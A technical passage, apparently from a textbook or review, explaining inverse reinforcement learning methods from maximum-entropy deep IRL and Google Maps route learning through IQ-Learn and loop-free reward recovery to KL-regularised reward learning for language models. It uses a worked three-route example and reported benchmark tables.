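Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the linear reward with a neural network that takes a description of a state and returns its reward. To train the network, they split the gradient into two factors:

∇L(θ) = Σ (μ_D(s) − μ_π(s)) ∇r_θ(s)

Here μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrator visits state s, and μ_π(s) is how often the soft policy does. The difference μ_D(s) − μ_π(s) is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward of that state. Backpropagation computes the other factor, the gradient of that reward with respect to the network's weights.

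The ten trips on the three-route map show what the network receives. At w = 1, the uses of each road per trip are:

| Road | Recorded | Soft policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to junction | 0.9 | 0.788 | +0.112 |
| Direct | 0.1 | 0.212 | −0.112 |
| Road a | 0.7 | 0.576 | +0.124 |
| Road b | 0.2 | 0.212 | −0.012 |

A positive difference means the reward for that road should rise. With the reward −w × length, the derivative of each road's reward with respect to w is minus its length. Multiplying each difference by its road's derivative and summing the results gives +0.124, the gradient found earlier. With a network, backpropagation takes the same four differences as the error signal and computes how each weight should change. Roads with similar descriptions share weights, so a correction to one road also changes the others.

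As with a linear reward, the planner only has to return accurate visitation frequencies and does not need to be differentiable. This avoids differentiating through the planner's sweeps, which for 200 sweeps would mean storing or recomputing 200 tables of values.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on two artificial problems. Objectworld is a grid of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects scattered over it. The reward is positive in cells within distance 3 of one colour and distance 2 of another, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere. In Binaryworld every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the three-by-three block centred on it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. No linear reward can represent this, because in a linear reward each extra blue cell changes the reward by the same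 amount on average.

The demonstrations came from the optimal policy with 30% of actions replaced by random ones. The researchers measured how much true reward an agent would lose by planning with the learned reward. On Objectworld, a method based on Gaussian processes learned well from few demonstrations, and the network caught up when given more. The network did better on Binaryworld, because the Gaussian process method relies on similar descriptions having similar rewards, and there a single cell can switch the reward from positive to negative. A deeper network could also learn from the raw grid without hand-made descriptions of the surroundings, though it needed more demonstrations.

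These results showed in 2015 that a flexible reward could work with an unchanged planner. They did not show whether the planner could handle a large map, because a sweep over 1,024 cells with five actions takes only 5,120 updates.

### Soft near the driver, hard further away

The Google Maps study used neural rewards on a road network with about 200 million states. To reduce the number of sweeps, its authors developed receding-horizon inverse planning. The modelled driver chooses softly for the next H moves and then follows the best route to the destination:

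```
1  v(s) = highest total reward from s to the destination
2  repeat H times, for every s except the destination:
       Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + v(s')
       v(s)   = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a))
3  for the first H moves, use π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − v(s))
4  after that, follow the highest-reward route
```

Line 1 uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the best routes to a destination without repeated sweeps, provided no road has a positive reward. Only lines 2 and 3 need the soft planner, which takes more computation. The horizon is called receding because the model starts a new one at every junction on the recorded route, so it gives a soft probability to each decision the driver made.

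The gradient at each recorded junction is the difference between two forecasts of road use. One starts with the move the driver made, and the other starts at the junction before any move. For intermediate values of H, the published algorithm is slightly inexact because it uses the policy from the last sweep for all H moves. An exact gradient would use the policy from one sweep earlier at each successive move, because fewer soft moves remain.

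Three older algorithms appear at particular values of H. With H = 0 the planner is hard throughout, as in maximum margin planning. With H = 1 it makes a soft choice between hard values, which is the action-based model from the taxi study. With unlimited H it is soft value iteration. On the three-route map no trip has more than two moves, so H = 2 already gives the full soft values:

| Horizon | Gradient at w = 1 | Best w for the ten trips |
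|---|---|---|
| H = 0 | −0.300 | 0 |
| H = 1 | +0.211 | 1.674 |
| H = 2 or more | +0.124 | 1.540 |

With H = 0, the planned route has length 2 for every positive w, while the recorded trips average 2.3. The gradient therefore stays at −0.3 and pushes w down to zero, where all routes tie. Maximum margin planning is meant to prevent this by giving its planner a bonus for leaving the recorded route, so the recorded route has to win by a margin. With H = 1, the estimate is w = log(16/3) = 1.674, because the driver took the better road in 16 of 19 decisions. A single soft move is enough here for a sensible estimate, though not the same one.

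A hard planner can still be useful when the demonstrations rarely conflict. *TravSUITE* (2026) learns a cost map for off-road driving from 50-metre stretches of expert driving. Like Wulfmeier and colleagues, it trains its networks on a visitation difference, but it computes the learner's visitations from a single optimal trajectory. If each stretch of ground has only one recorded path, training can aim to make that path optimal. If experts took several paths across the same ground, the method would have the problem described in the first row of the table.

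### What Google measured

The demonstrations in the Google Maps study were anonymised trips by people using the app's navigation mode, collected over two weeks and split by date into 110 million for training and 10 million for validation. The study compared a linear reward with 3,900 parameters worldwide, a neural network with 144,000, and a third reward with a separate parameter for each of 360 million road links. A penalty kept most of the third reward's parameters near zero.

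The researchers compared the planners in nine metropolitan areas because training on the whole world took too much computation to repeat. The table gives the percentage of driving trips in which the highest-reward route exactly matched the driver's.

| Planner | Linear reward | Network plus per-link numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 | – |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | – |
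| Maximum margin planning (H = 0) | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Action-based model (H = 1) | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Soft value iteration | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 50.3 |

The more flexible reward adds about five percentage points under every soft planner. Making the first move soft adds about three points, though maximum margin planning did better with the per-link numbers alone (48.5%), which narrows that gap. Making later moves soft as well adds at most 0.4 points.

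A horizon of ten moves gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than ordinary soft value iteration. The researchers suggest that people may weigh all the nearby options and approximate the rest of the trip. The accuracy results are weak evidence for this. The receding-horizon planner's lead over the next-best method had a p-value of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers such as mopeds, although the researchers argue that their test was conservative. Faster training is a better reason to use a short horizon. With a finite horizon, the planner also sums over finitely many paths, so the soft values cannot diverge as they can on a map with loops that carry too small a penalty.

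The final driving model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It matched 49.6% of trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline, a relative gain of about 16%. The paper's other headline figure, a 24% gain for two-wheelers, comes only from the nine metropolitan areas.

All of these are offline results on held-out trips. According to the study, Google Maps applied the method, but the study reports no experiment on whether users preferred the new routes or arrived sooner with them. The drivers were also using navigation during the recorded trips, so the app's existing suggestions probably influenced some of their choices.

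A match also doesn't show that the model has learned what drivers like. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. The model learned a large positive correction for that road, which cancelled the mistaken private-road penalty. The correction improves the routes, but it reflects a fault in the map. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward can absorb closures, missing information and GPS errors in this way. They recommend representing these separately when predicting the effect of a toll or a road closure.

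Accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of the probabilities. Under the receding-horizon planner, the per-link numbers alone matched 49.3% of driving trips, with an average negative log-likelihood of 26.7 per trip. Adding the network raised the match rate by only one percentage point but cut the negative log-likelihood to 2.9.

Learning a reward rather than a policy was practical for Google because a reward needs only one number per link, whereas a policy for every destination would need one for every combination of segment, exit and destination. Google can compute the rewards in advance and store them. When a user asks for a route, a fast hard planner finds the one with the highest reward, so the soft planner runs only during training.

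### Starting nearer the answer

When the corrected 2008 algorithm plans a trip of 100 segments, the starting point has no value until the hundredth sweep. The Google Maps study instead initializes each segment's value to that of its best route, as in line 1 of the receding-horizon algorithm. This is closer to the answer because the best route is one term in the sum over routes. From home on the three-route map with w = 1, the best route contributes e⁻² = 0.135 to a final Z of 0.235. The new initialization alone made full soft value iteration train 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

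A planner can also start from its solution for the previous reward, which should be close to the new one if the last gradient step was small. Suppose a discounted problem has γ = 0.99, the old values are wrong by at most 0.1, and starting from zero would mean an error of 100. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes 230 sweeps from the old values and 917 from zero. Guaranteeing an error below one millionth takes 1,146 and 1,833. The saving is 687 sweeps in both cases, so it matters most when the analyst can accept a larger error.

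Reusing old solutions is awkward on a road map because each destination has its own table of values. Storing a table for each of the 320,000 trips in the earlier estimate would take about 40 billion numbers, and it would not help with destinations that appear only once. Dijkstra's algorithm avoids this storage by computing new initial values from the current reward.

Neither warm start changes the gradient if the planner runs until it converges, because the solution is the same. If the planner stops early, the starting point affects the bias. Stopping after H sweeps from the best-route values gives the soft policy of the receding-horizon model, which includes only the best route beyond the horizon. Stopping early from the old values gives a policy that lags behind the current reward.

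### Making the map smaller

Two changes to the graph reduce the work in every sweep. Programs for graphics processors usually give each segment the same number of slots for exits, so a few complicated junctions force every segment to carry empty slots. The Google Maps study splits such junctions. A junction with five exits can become one with two exits and a free link to another with the remaining three. This leaves the soft values unchanged because log-sum-exps nest:

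log(e^x + e^y + e^z) = log(e^x + exp(log(e^y + e^z)))

The gradient is therefore also exact, apart from a small complication when the horizon is finite, because the free link then uses up one of the H soft moves.

The other change merges a segment that has only one exit with the segment that follows it, and adds their features together. Every driver who enters the first segment also uses the second, so merging them removes no choices. If the reward is linear, the merged segment has the right reward and the gradient is exact, but with a neural network both are only approximate. For example, if the network had learned a penalty equal to the square of the length, two segments of length 1 would have a total penalty of 2 separately but 4 after merging. Backpropagation would then compute slopes for a segment of length 2 that isn't on the original map.

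| Graph | Segments | Exit slots | Training steps per second | Routes matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 124,402 | 4.9 | 0.373 | 45.4% |
| Split | 125,278 | 3.0 | 0.412 | 45.5% |
| Merged | 84,069 | 4.9 | 0.843 | 45.5% |
| Both | 84,944 | 3.0 | 0.993 | 45.5% |

At these speeds, 40,000 steps would take about 30 hours on the original graph and 11 hours on the compressed one. The approximation barely changed the match rate.

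The number of updates does not always predict running time. In a test on the city of Bekasi, a data format that stores no empty slots was 50 times slower. Solving the forward pass as a linear system was faster than repeated sweeps only up to about 10,000 segments. *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) also cites the inversion of large matrices as a reason soft planning remains difficult on large road networks. The alternative it studies predicts the flow on every link directly, but it may assign zero flow to a link that a driver used. The likelihood is then zero, as it was with the hard planner.

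### Exploring only the paths that matter

Most of a city is irrelevant to any one trip, so *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control* (Monfort, 2017) adapts A\* search to avoid planning over the irrelevant parts. Ordinary A\* looks for a single best route. It keeps a list of places it has reached but not explored, and next explores the one with the lowest sum of the cost so far and a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high.

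Monfort's simpler method, heuristic-guided soft value iteration, gives every unexplored state an optimistic value. It samples trips from the resulting soft policy, explores the states they reach, and updates the values backwards along each trip. It rarely has to explore or update states that look unpromising even with optimistic values. However, the method has no bound on its error.

The error guarantee belongs to a second algorithm, SoftStar. It explores states in order of how much they could still add to Z. Let d(s) be the soft cost from the start to s over the paths found so far, meaning −log Σ exp(−cost). Let h(s) be a lower bound on the soft cost from s to the destination. Then

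Z − Z_found ≤ Σ exp(−d(s) − h(s))

where Z_found covers the complete paths already found and the sum runs over the states still on the list. The search can stop once the right side is small enough. A backward pass over the explored states then gives the action probabilities and the gradient. Monfort proves that the search can reach any accuracy if the total soft cost is finite and exploring a state never loosens the bound.

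A heuristic that is safe for ordinary A\* may not be safe here. On the three-route map, the shortest road from the junction to work has length 1, but the soft cost is only 0.687 because there are two roads to choose from. Using 1 as the lower bound would make the guarantee false.

A small error in Z can also cause a proportionally larger error in the gradient. In an earlier example, leaving out a fourth route of length 5 lowered the fitted w from 1.614 to 1.540, and a search that stops before exploring that route has the same effect. At w = 1 the route has only 2.8% of the total weight, but including it raises the model's expected length from 2.424 to 2.496 and the gradient from +0.124 to +0.196.

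Monfort also bounds the error in expected cost, which is at most the ratio of missing to found weight multiplied by the difference in average cost between the missing and the found paths. In the example, the bound is 0.029 × 2.576 = 0.074, and the actual error is 0.072. On a real map the average cost of the missing paths is unknown, so using the bound requires a further assumption that limits the entropy of the path distribution.

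In a synthetic test with 20,000 states, SoftStar took more than 26 minutes without a heuristic and about one second with a heuristic that was at least 75% of the true soft cost. A good heuristic can therefore save a lot of time, but constructing this one required already knowing the true soft cost, which SoftStar is meant to estimate.

Two more realistic tests use human data. The first was to predict the order of pen strokes in handwritten letters. Each state has to record which lines are already drawn, so a letter K with 15 lines and 16 points has about 9.5 million states. The second was to predict what professional footballers would do with the ball. It has about 2 million states and 1,433 possible actions, so a full sweep takes 2.9 billion updates.

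| Training time | Letters | Football |
|---|---|---|
| SoftStar | 5 hours | 12 hours |
| Heuristic-guided soft value iteration | 9 hours | 17 hours |
| Earlier sampling-based approximation | 10 hours | 20 hours |

SoftStar also predicted held-out behaviour better after the same number of passes through the data. Monfort attributes this to more accurate gradients, which is plausible because the other two methods estimate visitation frequencies from sampled trips.

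### Soft planners in recent transport research

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the standard method as solving the soft Bellman equation and computing visitation frequencies at every iteration. Route-choice models such as the one in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) use the same recursion and are estimated by maximum likelihood. Tran and colleagues consider repeated planning for different destinations a main limitation of these models. They suggest warm starts, graph compression, and learning an approximate value function that works for many destinations. They want to keep an exact or certified soft planner in the model, because a network that predicts each turn well may still fail to reach the destination.

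Planning takes much more computation when researchers model a whole day instead of one trip, because the state then has to include the time, the money left and the activities already completed. With 1,000 locations, 96 quarter-hours and five errands that may or may not be done, there are 1,000 × 96 × 2⁵ ≈ 3.1 million states, even before including money.

*Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* describes an earlier method that cut estimation time by up to a factor of 30, but could not include attributes of individual travellers. The paper's own proposal gives the rewards and soft values to an optimiser together, as Su and Judd did for bus engines. The difference is that it replaces the equation for each soft value with an inequality:

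V(s) ≥ log Σ exp(r(s,a) + V(s′))

With a linear reward, the values that satisfy this inequality form a convex set, while those that satisfy the original equation generally do not. The likelihood rises as the soft value of the starting point falls, so the optimiser lowers the values until the inequality becomes an equality wherever it affects the result. Any optimum is then global, and no inner loop can diverge during the search. The paper reports order-of-magnitude speed-ups on moderately sized problems.

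However, the optimiser needs a separate set of values for each recorded trip. For the 1,850 training trips and 300,000 road segments in Pittsburgh, that would be 555 million unknowns. The paper therefore removes states and links that contribute little to the likelihood before solving the problem. Removing them carries the same risk as stopping SoftStar early.

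## Simulated robots and language models: shortening or removing the inner loop

The road-map planners had a complete list of segments and a known result for every move, but neither is available for robots. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) trained a simulated arm with seven joints to push a peg into a hole. Even with only ten levels for each joint's angle and ten for its speed, there would be 10¹⁴ states. Ten torque levels per motor would give 10⁷ actions in each state, so a single sweep would take 10²¹ updates.

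Without a grid, the log-sum-exp becomes an integral over actions:

V(s) = τ log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) da

This integral generally has no formula when Q is a neural network. The average over next states can't be computed exactly either, because nobody has an exact model of how the peg slides against the table. The program can learn what an action does only by trying it.

The methods below replace progressively more of the inner loop. The earliest still train a planner alongside the reward, while the most recent recovers a reward without a planner.

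### Planners that learn by practice

Finn and colleagues kept the path distribution of the Pittsburgh taxi study but estimated its normaliser Z from sampled trajectories. If a sampler produces trajectory ζ with probability q(ζ), the estimate from M samples is

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(ζ)) / q(ζ)

where R(ζ) is the total reward. Dividing by q corrects for the sampler's habit of producing some trajectories more often than others.

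On the three-route map with w = 1, suppose the sampler picks each route with probability one third. A sample of the route via a contributes 3e⁻² = 0.406, and a sample of either longer route contributes 3e⁻³ = 0.149. The average converges to the correct Z of 0.235, but a single sample can be 73% too high. The ideal sampler follows the soft policy, which the planner was supposed to find, because every sample then gives exactly 0.235.

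Finn and colleagues resolve this circularity by improving the reward and the controller together. The robot practises with its current controller, and the program updates the reward using the trajectories collected so far. An optimiser then moves the controller a limited distance towards the soft policy for the new reward. This method requires a robot that can practise, and its estimate of Z is poor if the robot has tried only a narrow range of trajectories.

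A real robot trained with the method, using 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each task, placed a plate in a rack in every trial and poured almonds into a cup in 84.7% of trials. An earlier method that didn't adapt its sampler succeeded in 0% and 10% of trials, respectively.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided estimating Z by training a classifier to tell demonstrated actions from the learner's own:

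D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). On average this is f plus an entropy bonus, so the learner is solving a soft planning problem with f as the reward. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy.

At the optimum, f equals log π. On the three-route map, log π is the alternative reward from the discussion of bus engines, which reproduced the driver's routes but mispredicted the effect of roadworks. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g(s) that depends only on the state and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s). They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant in deterministic environments, if the true reward also depends only on the state and the transitions satisfy a further condition.

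The three-route map fails that condition. If each road is treated as a state, a state-only reward can include its length. Adding 1 to the reward of the short road to the junction and subtracting 1 from the rewards of roads a and b leaves every route's total unchanged, so the driver's trips can't rule out the new reward. But if roadworks divert the direct road so that it leads to the junction, the new reward predicts that 95% of drivers will take the short road, compared with 88% under the true one.

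### One policy step per reward step

Zeng and colleagues train an explicit reward and a soft policy but make only one policy improvement between reward updates:

```
1  evaluate: find the soft Q-values of the current policy for r_θ
2  improve:  set π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a))
3  sample:   take one demonstration and one trajectory from π
4  update:   θ = θ + α × (Σ γᵗ∇r on the demonstration
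                          − Σ γᵗ∇r on the policy's trajectory)
5  repeat from line 1
```

The ten trips on the three-route map show why one improvement can be enough. The calculation starts at w = 1 with a policy that chooses each road with probability one half, and it uses exact averages instead of samples. The soft value of the junction under this policy is −1.5 + 0.693 = −0.807. After one improvement, the policy takes the road to the junction with probability 0.767, compared with 0.788 under the exact soft policy. The gradient is +0.139, compared with +0.124 under the exact soft policy.

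With a step size of 1, w rises to 1.139. After the next policy improvement, the gradient is +0.0905, and the exact value is +0.0903. The policy is already close to optimal for the new w because w moved only a little.

The convergence proof relies on the same difference in speed. For a run of K iterations, Zeng and colleagues make the reward step size α proportional to 1/√K. The average error in the policy's log-probabilities and the average squared gradient then both shrink at least as fast as 1/√K, so tightening the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many iterations. The guarantee assumes a smooth reward function and exact policy evaluation. As with an exact planner, convergence to the best likelihood is guaranteed only for a linear reward.

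For robots, Zeng and colleagues replace lines 1 and 2 with soft actor-critic, which trains a Q-network and a policy network by trial and error. Both networks start from their previous weights and train for ten episodes with a step size of 0.003. The reward network then takes one step with a step size of 0.0001.

They tested this version on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, with one demonstration of each task. The better of two variants, one with a state-only reward and one with a state-action reward, earned between 84% and 101% of the demonstrator's score. Directly copying the recorded actions never earned more than 13%. On four of the five robots, the advantage over f-IRL, an earlier method that matches the states a demonstrator visits, was smaller than the spread between runs. The experiments therefore support using the single loop as a shortcut, but they don't show that it imitates much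 better than f-IRL, its closest competitor.

### Reading the reward off one Q-function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, learn a single soft Q-function. Any Q-function already determines a soft value V, a soft policy exp(Q − V) and, by the inversion formula, the reward that makes this policy optimal:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E V(s′)

The program starts from the solution of a planning problem and works out which reward it solves, so there is nothing left to plan. It chooses Q to maximise

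E_D[ φ(Q(s,a) − γ E V(s′)) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

where E_D averages over the demonstrated steps. If φ(x) = x, this is the demonstrator's reward minus the soft value of the start, the same likelihood as before up to scale but now expressed through Q. Garg and colleagues usually set φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), which penalises large rewards. (Here α sets the strength of the penalty and is not a step size.) The objective is concave in Q, although a neural network's weights need not inherit that property.

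The program can compute V exactly when there are only a few possible actions. A robot's actions are continuous, so computing V requires an integral over them. Garg and colleagues train a policy network to approximate this integral, alternating between updates to that network and updates to Q. Their method needs no separate reward network but still requires some policy optimisation. Training can use interaction with the environment or only the recorded transitions.

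Zeng and colleagues could not match the method's original results. They reported their own lower scores for three robots and copied the original scores for the other two. Because the two papers used different demonstrators, the table gives each result as a percentage of its own demonstrator's score.

| Robot | Single loop | IQ-Learn, repeat run | IQ-Learn, original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 87% | 83% | 100% |
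| Half-Cheetah | 88% | 82% | 100% |
| Walker | 84% | 74% | 97% |
| Ant | 84% | – | 93% |
| Humanoid | 101% | – | 98% |

Going by the original figures, IQ-Learn imitates at least as well as the single loop on most of these robots. But the repeat runs suggest its results are sensitive to details of the set-up.

Garg and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards on Hopper. They acknowledge, however, that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and so do not transfer easily. The three-route map shows how this happens. Suppose the demonstrations follow the soft policy for w = 1 exactly, and the penalty on large rewards is too weak to disturb the fit. Many rewards explain this policy, and the penalty selects the one with the smallest average square over the recorded steps:

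| Road | True reward | Selected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to junction | −1 | 0.128 |
| Direct | −3 | −0.475 |
| Road a | −1 | 0.397 |
| Road b | −2 | −0.603 |

Both rewards fit the original trips. But after the same roadworks, the selected reward predicts that the share taking the short road to the junction will fall from 0.788 to 0.646 instead of rising to 0.881. The penalty favours whichever shaped reward is small on the original map, and it contains no information about what the driver wants.

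### Recovering the reward in sequence

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the alternation between reward and policy updates. The method first trains a diffusion policy, a network that imitates demonstrations by removing noise. The network learns to predict random noise added to recorded actions. After rescaling, its prediction estimates ∇ₐ log π(a|s), the direction in which a small change to an action would make it more typical of the demonstrator.

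Under the soft policy, log π(a|s) is (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ. V does not depend on the action, so

∇ₐ Q(s,a) = τ ∇ₐ log π(a|s)

For example, suppose a driver's steering angle a in some state follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Integrating the slope gives Q = −τ(a − m)²/(2σ²) plus an unknown constant. If the driver always steers within a narrow range, σ is small, and the inferred Q falls sharply with even small deviations from m.

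The first stage fits a Q-network to these slopes. It also tries to score each recorded action at least a margin ξ above slightly altered versions of it. With Q fixed, the program trains a value network by minimising the average of

exp(z) − z − 1, with z = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ

over actions drawn from a reference policy, such as uniformly random actions. The minimum occurs where exp(z) averages 1, which means that V is τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q/τ). This is the log-sum-exp with an average in place of the sum. The program has replaced the integral with a regression on samples.

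The slopes don't determine the constant in each state, so the second stage learns an offset b(s) and adds it to both Q and V. The program chooses offsets that keep the reward implied by the Bellman equation small on the available transitions, with a penalty on the offsets. It also pushes Q towards zero in terminal states, then refits V to the corrected Q.

In the third stage, a reward network learns to predict Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each transition, after some clipping and rescaling. Each stage runs once and leaves the earlier results unchanged. The procedure works from stored data, so it needs no interaction with the environment and no transition model.

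Chen and colleagues write the temperature as ε. If the first stage matched only slopes, doubling the temperature would only double Q, as the scaling identity implies. The margin ξ breaks this identity because it requires the same difference in Q at every temperature. In the smallest maze, a policy trained on the recovered reward succeeded 98% of the time with ξ = 1, but only 57% with ξ = 0.5 and 61% with ξ = 2.

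A low temperature also makes V harder to estimate. If a sampled action's Q exceeds the current V by 1, exp(z) is 2.7 at τ = 1 but about 22,000 at τ = 0.1, so a few samples can dominate the fit.

### Speed and reward recovery

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task: guiding a point through mazes of three sizes, doing kitchen chores with a robot arm (Franka Kitchen), manipulating a pen with a robot hand (Adroit Hand Pen), and pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T). The table gives correlations between learned and true rewards, and training times in hours, which include training the diffusion policy. The fastest alternative differs from task to task.

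| Task | Loop-free, hours | Fastest alternative | IQ-Learn | Single loop | Loop-free, correlation | IQ-Learn | Single loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 6.88 | 9.76 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 10.10 | 13.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 10.88 | 13.33 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Franka Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 13.72 | 18.42 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
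| Push-T | 0.62 | 1.57 | 8.55 | 9.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Adroit Hand Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 14.88 | 18.52 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The loop-free method's headline speed-up is two to three times, with exact ratios to the fastest alternative ranging from 1.7 to 3.2. It also had the highest correlation on every task except Push-T, where a competing diffusion-based method reached 0.83.

The timings compare how long the methods take on equal amounts of data, not how long each takes to reach the same quality. They also appear to leave out the time needed to train a policy afterward. The loop-free method returns a reward, and a robot still needs a trained policy to act on it. Several of the slower methods produce a policy while learning the reward.

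Chen and colleagues trained such a policy for the mazes and the kitchen and measured its performance. They report results at or near the best in most settings. At the default settings, the policy succeeded 98% of the time in the small maze, 39% in the medium and 31% in the large. The large maze had the highest reward correlation of all six tasks, so a high correlation did not guarantee a reward that was easy to use. For Push-T and the pen, they tested only whether the reward could distinguish good trajectories from bad ones.

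### What the demonstrations must contain

The loop-free method needs many recorded actions because the first stage learns Q only around them. Chen and colleagues used 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, 200 each for Push-T and the pen, and 19 for the kitchen. Performance fell when they kept only half or a quarter of these. The single-loop experiments used one demonstration per robot but let the learner practise.

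The demonstrator's actions also have to vary in an informative way. If a demonstrator always takes the same action a₀ in some state, adding noise with standard deviation s produces a normal distribution around a₀, whose log density has slope −(a − a₀)/s². The steepness of the recovered Q then depends on the noise that the program added, not on how much the demonstrator would mind a deviation. Chen and colleagues found that large amounts of added noise hurt performance, with an eightfold increase in the noise coefficient cutting success in the small maze from 98% to 68%.

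Even when the actions vary, some of them are mistakes under the soft model and may have a lower Q than nearby alternatives. The margin in the first stage instead favours every recorded action over its neighbours. Using it therefore adds the assumption that the demonstrations are locally good.

The analyst must supply the reference policy too. If the reference already favours some actions, the reward needs to account for less of the behaviour. On three MuJoCo robots, switching from a uniform reference to a normal distribution whose mean depended on the state lowered the average return from 285 to 208 on Swimmer and from 4,933 to 4,722 on Walker, but raised it from 3,414 to 3,868 on Hopper. Chen and colleagues note that demonstrations alone generally can't separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

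### Testing the reward after the environment changes

A reward can correlate well with the true one and still lead to wrong predictions when the dynamics change. On the three-route map, counting each road once, the reward selected by the IQ-Learn penalty has a correlation of 0.83 with the true reward, and the reward log π has a correlation of 0.96. Both lead to wrong predictions about the effect of the roadworks.

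The second stage of the loop-free method has the same weakness, since it favors small rewards. Roads have no action slopes, but the recorded shares give log π directly, so we can apply the offset rule to the map. The rule selects exactly the reward in the IQ-Learn table if we use the ordinary log-sum-exp, take the demonstrations as the only data and add no extra penalty on the offsets. Chen and colleagues evaluated their rewards in the original environments, so their results don't show whether the method would do better on a robot with altered dynamics than it does on the map.

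Zeng and colleagues ran such a test. They recorded a demonstration from a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs. In one version, they learned a reward on the healthy robot and used it to train the disabled one. In the other, they trained the learner directly on the disabled robot, using the healthy robot's demonstration.

| Method | Transfer the reward | Transfer the demonstration |
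|---|---|---|
| True reward | 320 | 320 |
| Single loop, state-only reward | 188 | 222 |
| f-IRL | 156 | 189 |
| Adversarial IRL | 130 | −5 |
| IQ-Learn | −1 | −12 |

The single loop's reward transferred best, though it achieved only 59% of the true reward's score. IQ-Learn's reward was useless on the disabled robot. This agrees with the limitation that Garg and colleagues described, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, because the single loop used a reward that depended only on the state, and Zeng and colleagues do not list results for the state-only variant of IQ-Learn that Garg and colleagues describe. The table also covers only one pair of robots and has no error bars.

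Guided cost learning gives further evidence that a reward may fit the demonstrations only locally. When Finn and colleagues trained a new pouring policy from scratch on a learned reward, it succeeded in 34% of trials. The success rate was 84.7% (reported above) when they kept updating the reward while practising with the cup in its new position. Both approaches always worked for the plate. These tests changed only the target's position, which is milder than losing two legs.

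These results make IQ-Learn hard to justify when the reward must be reused elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' timings, IQ-Learn took only 10% to 30% less time than the single loop. The loop-free method was 7 to 23 times as fast as the single loop, a much better trade-off if the reward will stay in its original environment. For use under new dynamics, the evidence better supports the single loop with a state-only reward, and the saving in training time may not justify the risk of using another method.

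### Text as a map whose routes never rejoin

A language model writes a reply by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. The transitions are deterministic because choosing a token appends it to the text.

Developers usually start from an existing model and discourage large departures from it. They maximise the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and this reference model, π_ref. The general recursion that Chen and colleagues give for a reference policy then becomes

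Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = τ log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ)

with V zero after the final token. The coefficient of the divergence plays the role of the temperature. At a high τ the model stays close to the reference, and at a low τ it concentrates on the highest-scoring replies. Adding up the log-probabilities of a whole reply cancels the intermediate values, as it did on the road map. The probability of a reply y to prompt x is therefore

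π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((R(y) − V(x))/τ)

A reference policy can also fix the earlier problem with lanes. If the reference splits road b's probability between its two lanes, recording them separately leaves V at the junction unchanged. Likewise, a reward-trained language model need not favour an idea just because it can be worded in many ways.

Exact sweeps are still infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. In the city, one value per segment was enough for each destination because different routes meet again at junctions. Two texts that differ in their first token never reach the same state, so the number of states grows as fast as the number of possible replies, and backing up values saves no computation.

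A second difficulty is that the inversion formula also applies to text. If every token in every context can have its own reward, any policy that gives positive probability to the same tokens as the reference has a reward that explains it. Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood then gives the same policy as supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the demonstrated text. Learning a reward can improve on this only if the method restricts the reward or uses other information, such as text generated by the model.

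*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the second approach. The reward learns to separate demonstrations from the model's own text, while the policy learns to generate text that resembles the demonstrations. This approach is motivated by a problem with direct copying, in which a small early error can lead the model into contexts the demonstrations never covered. The review cites a regret bound for direct copying that grows with the square of the task length.

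### Learning a reward from demonstrated reasoning

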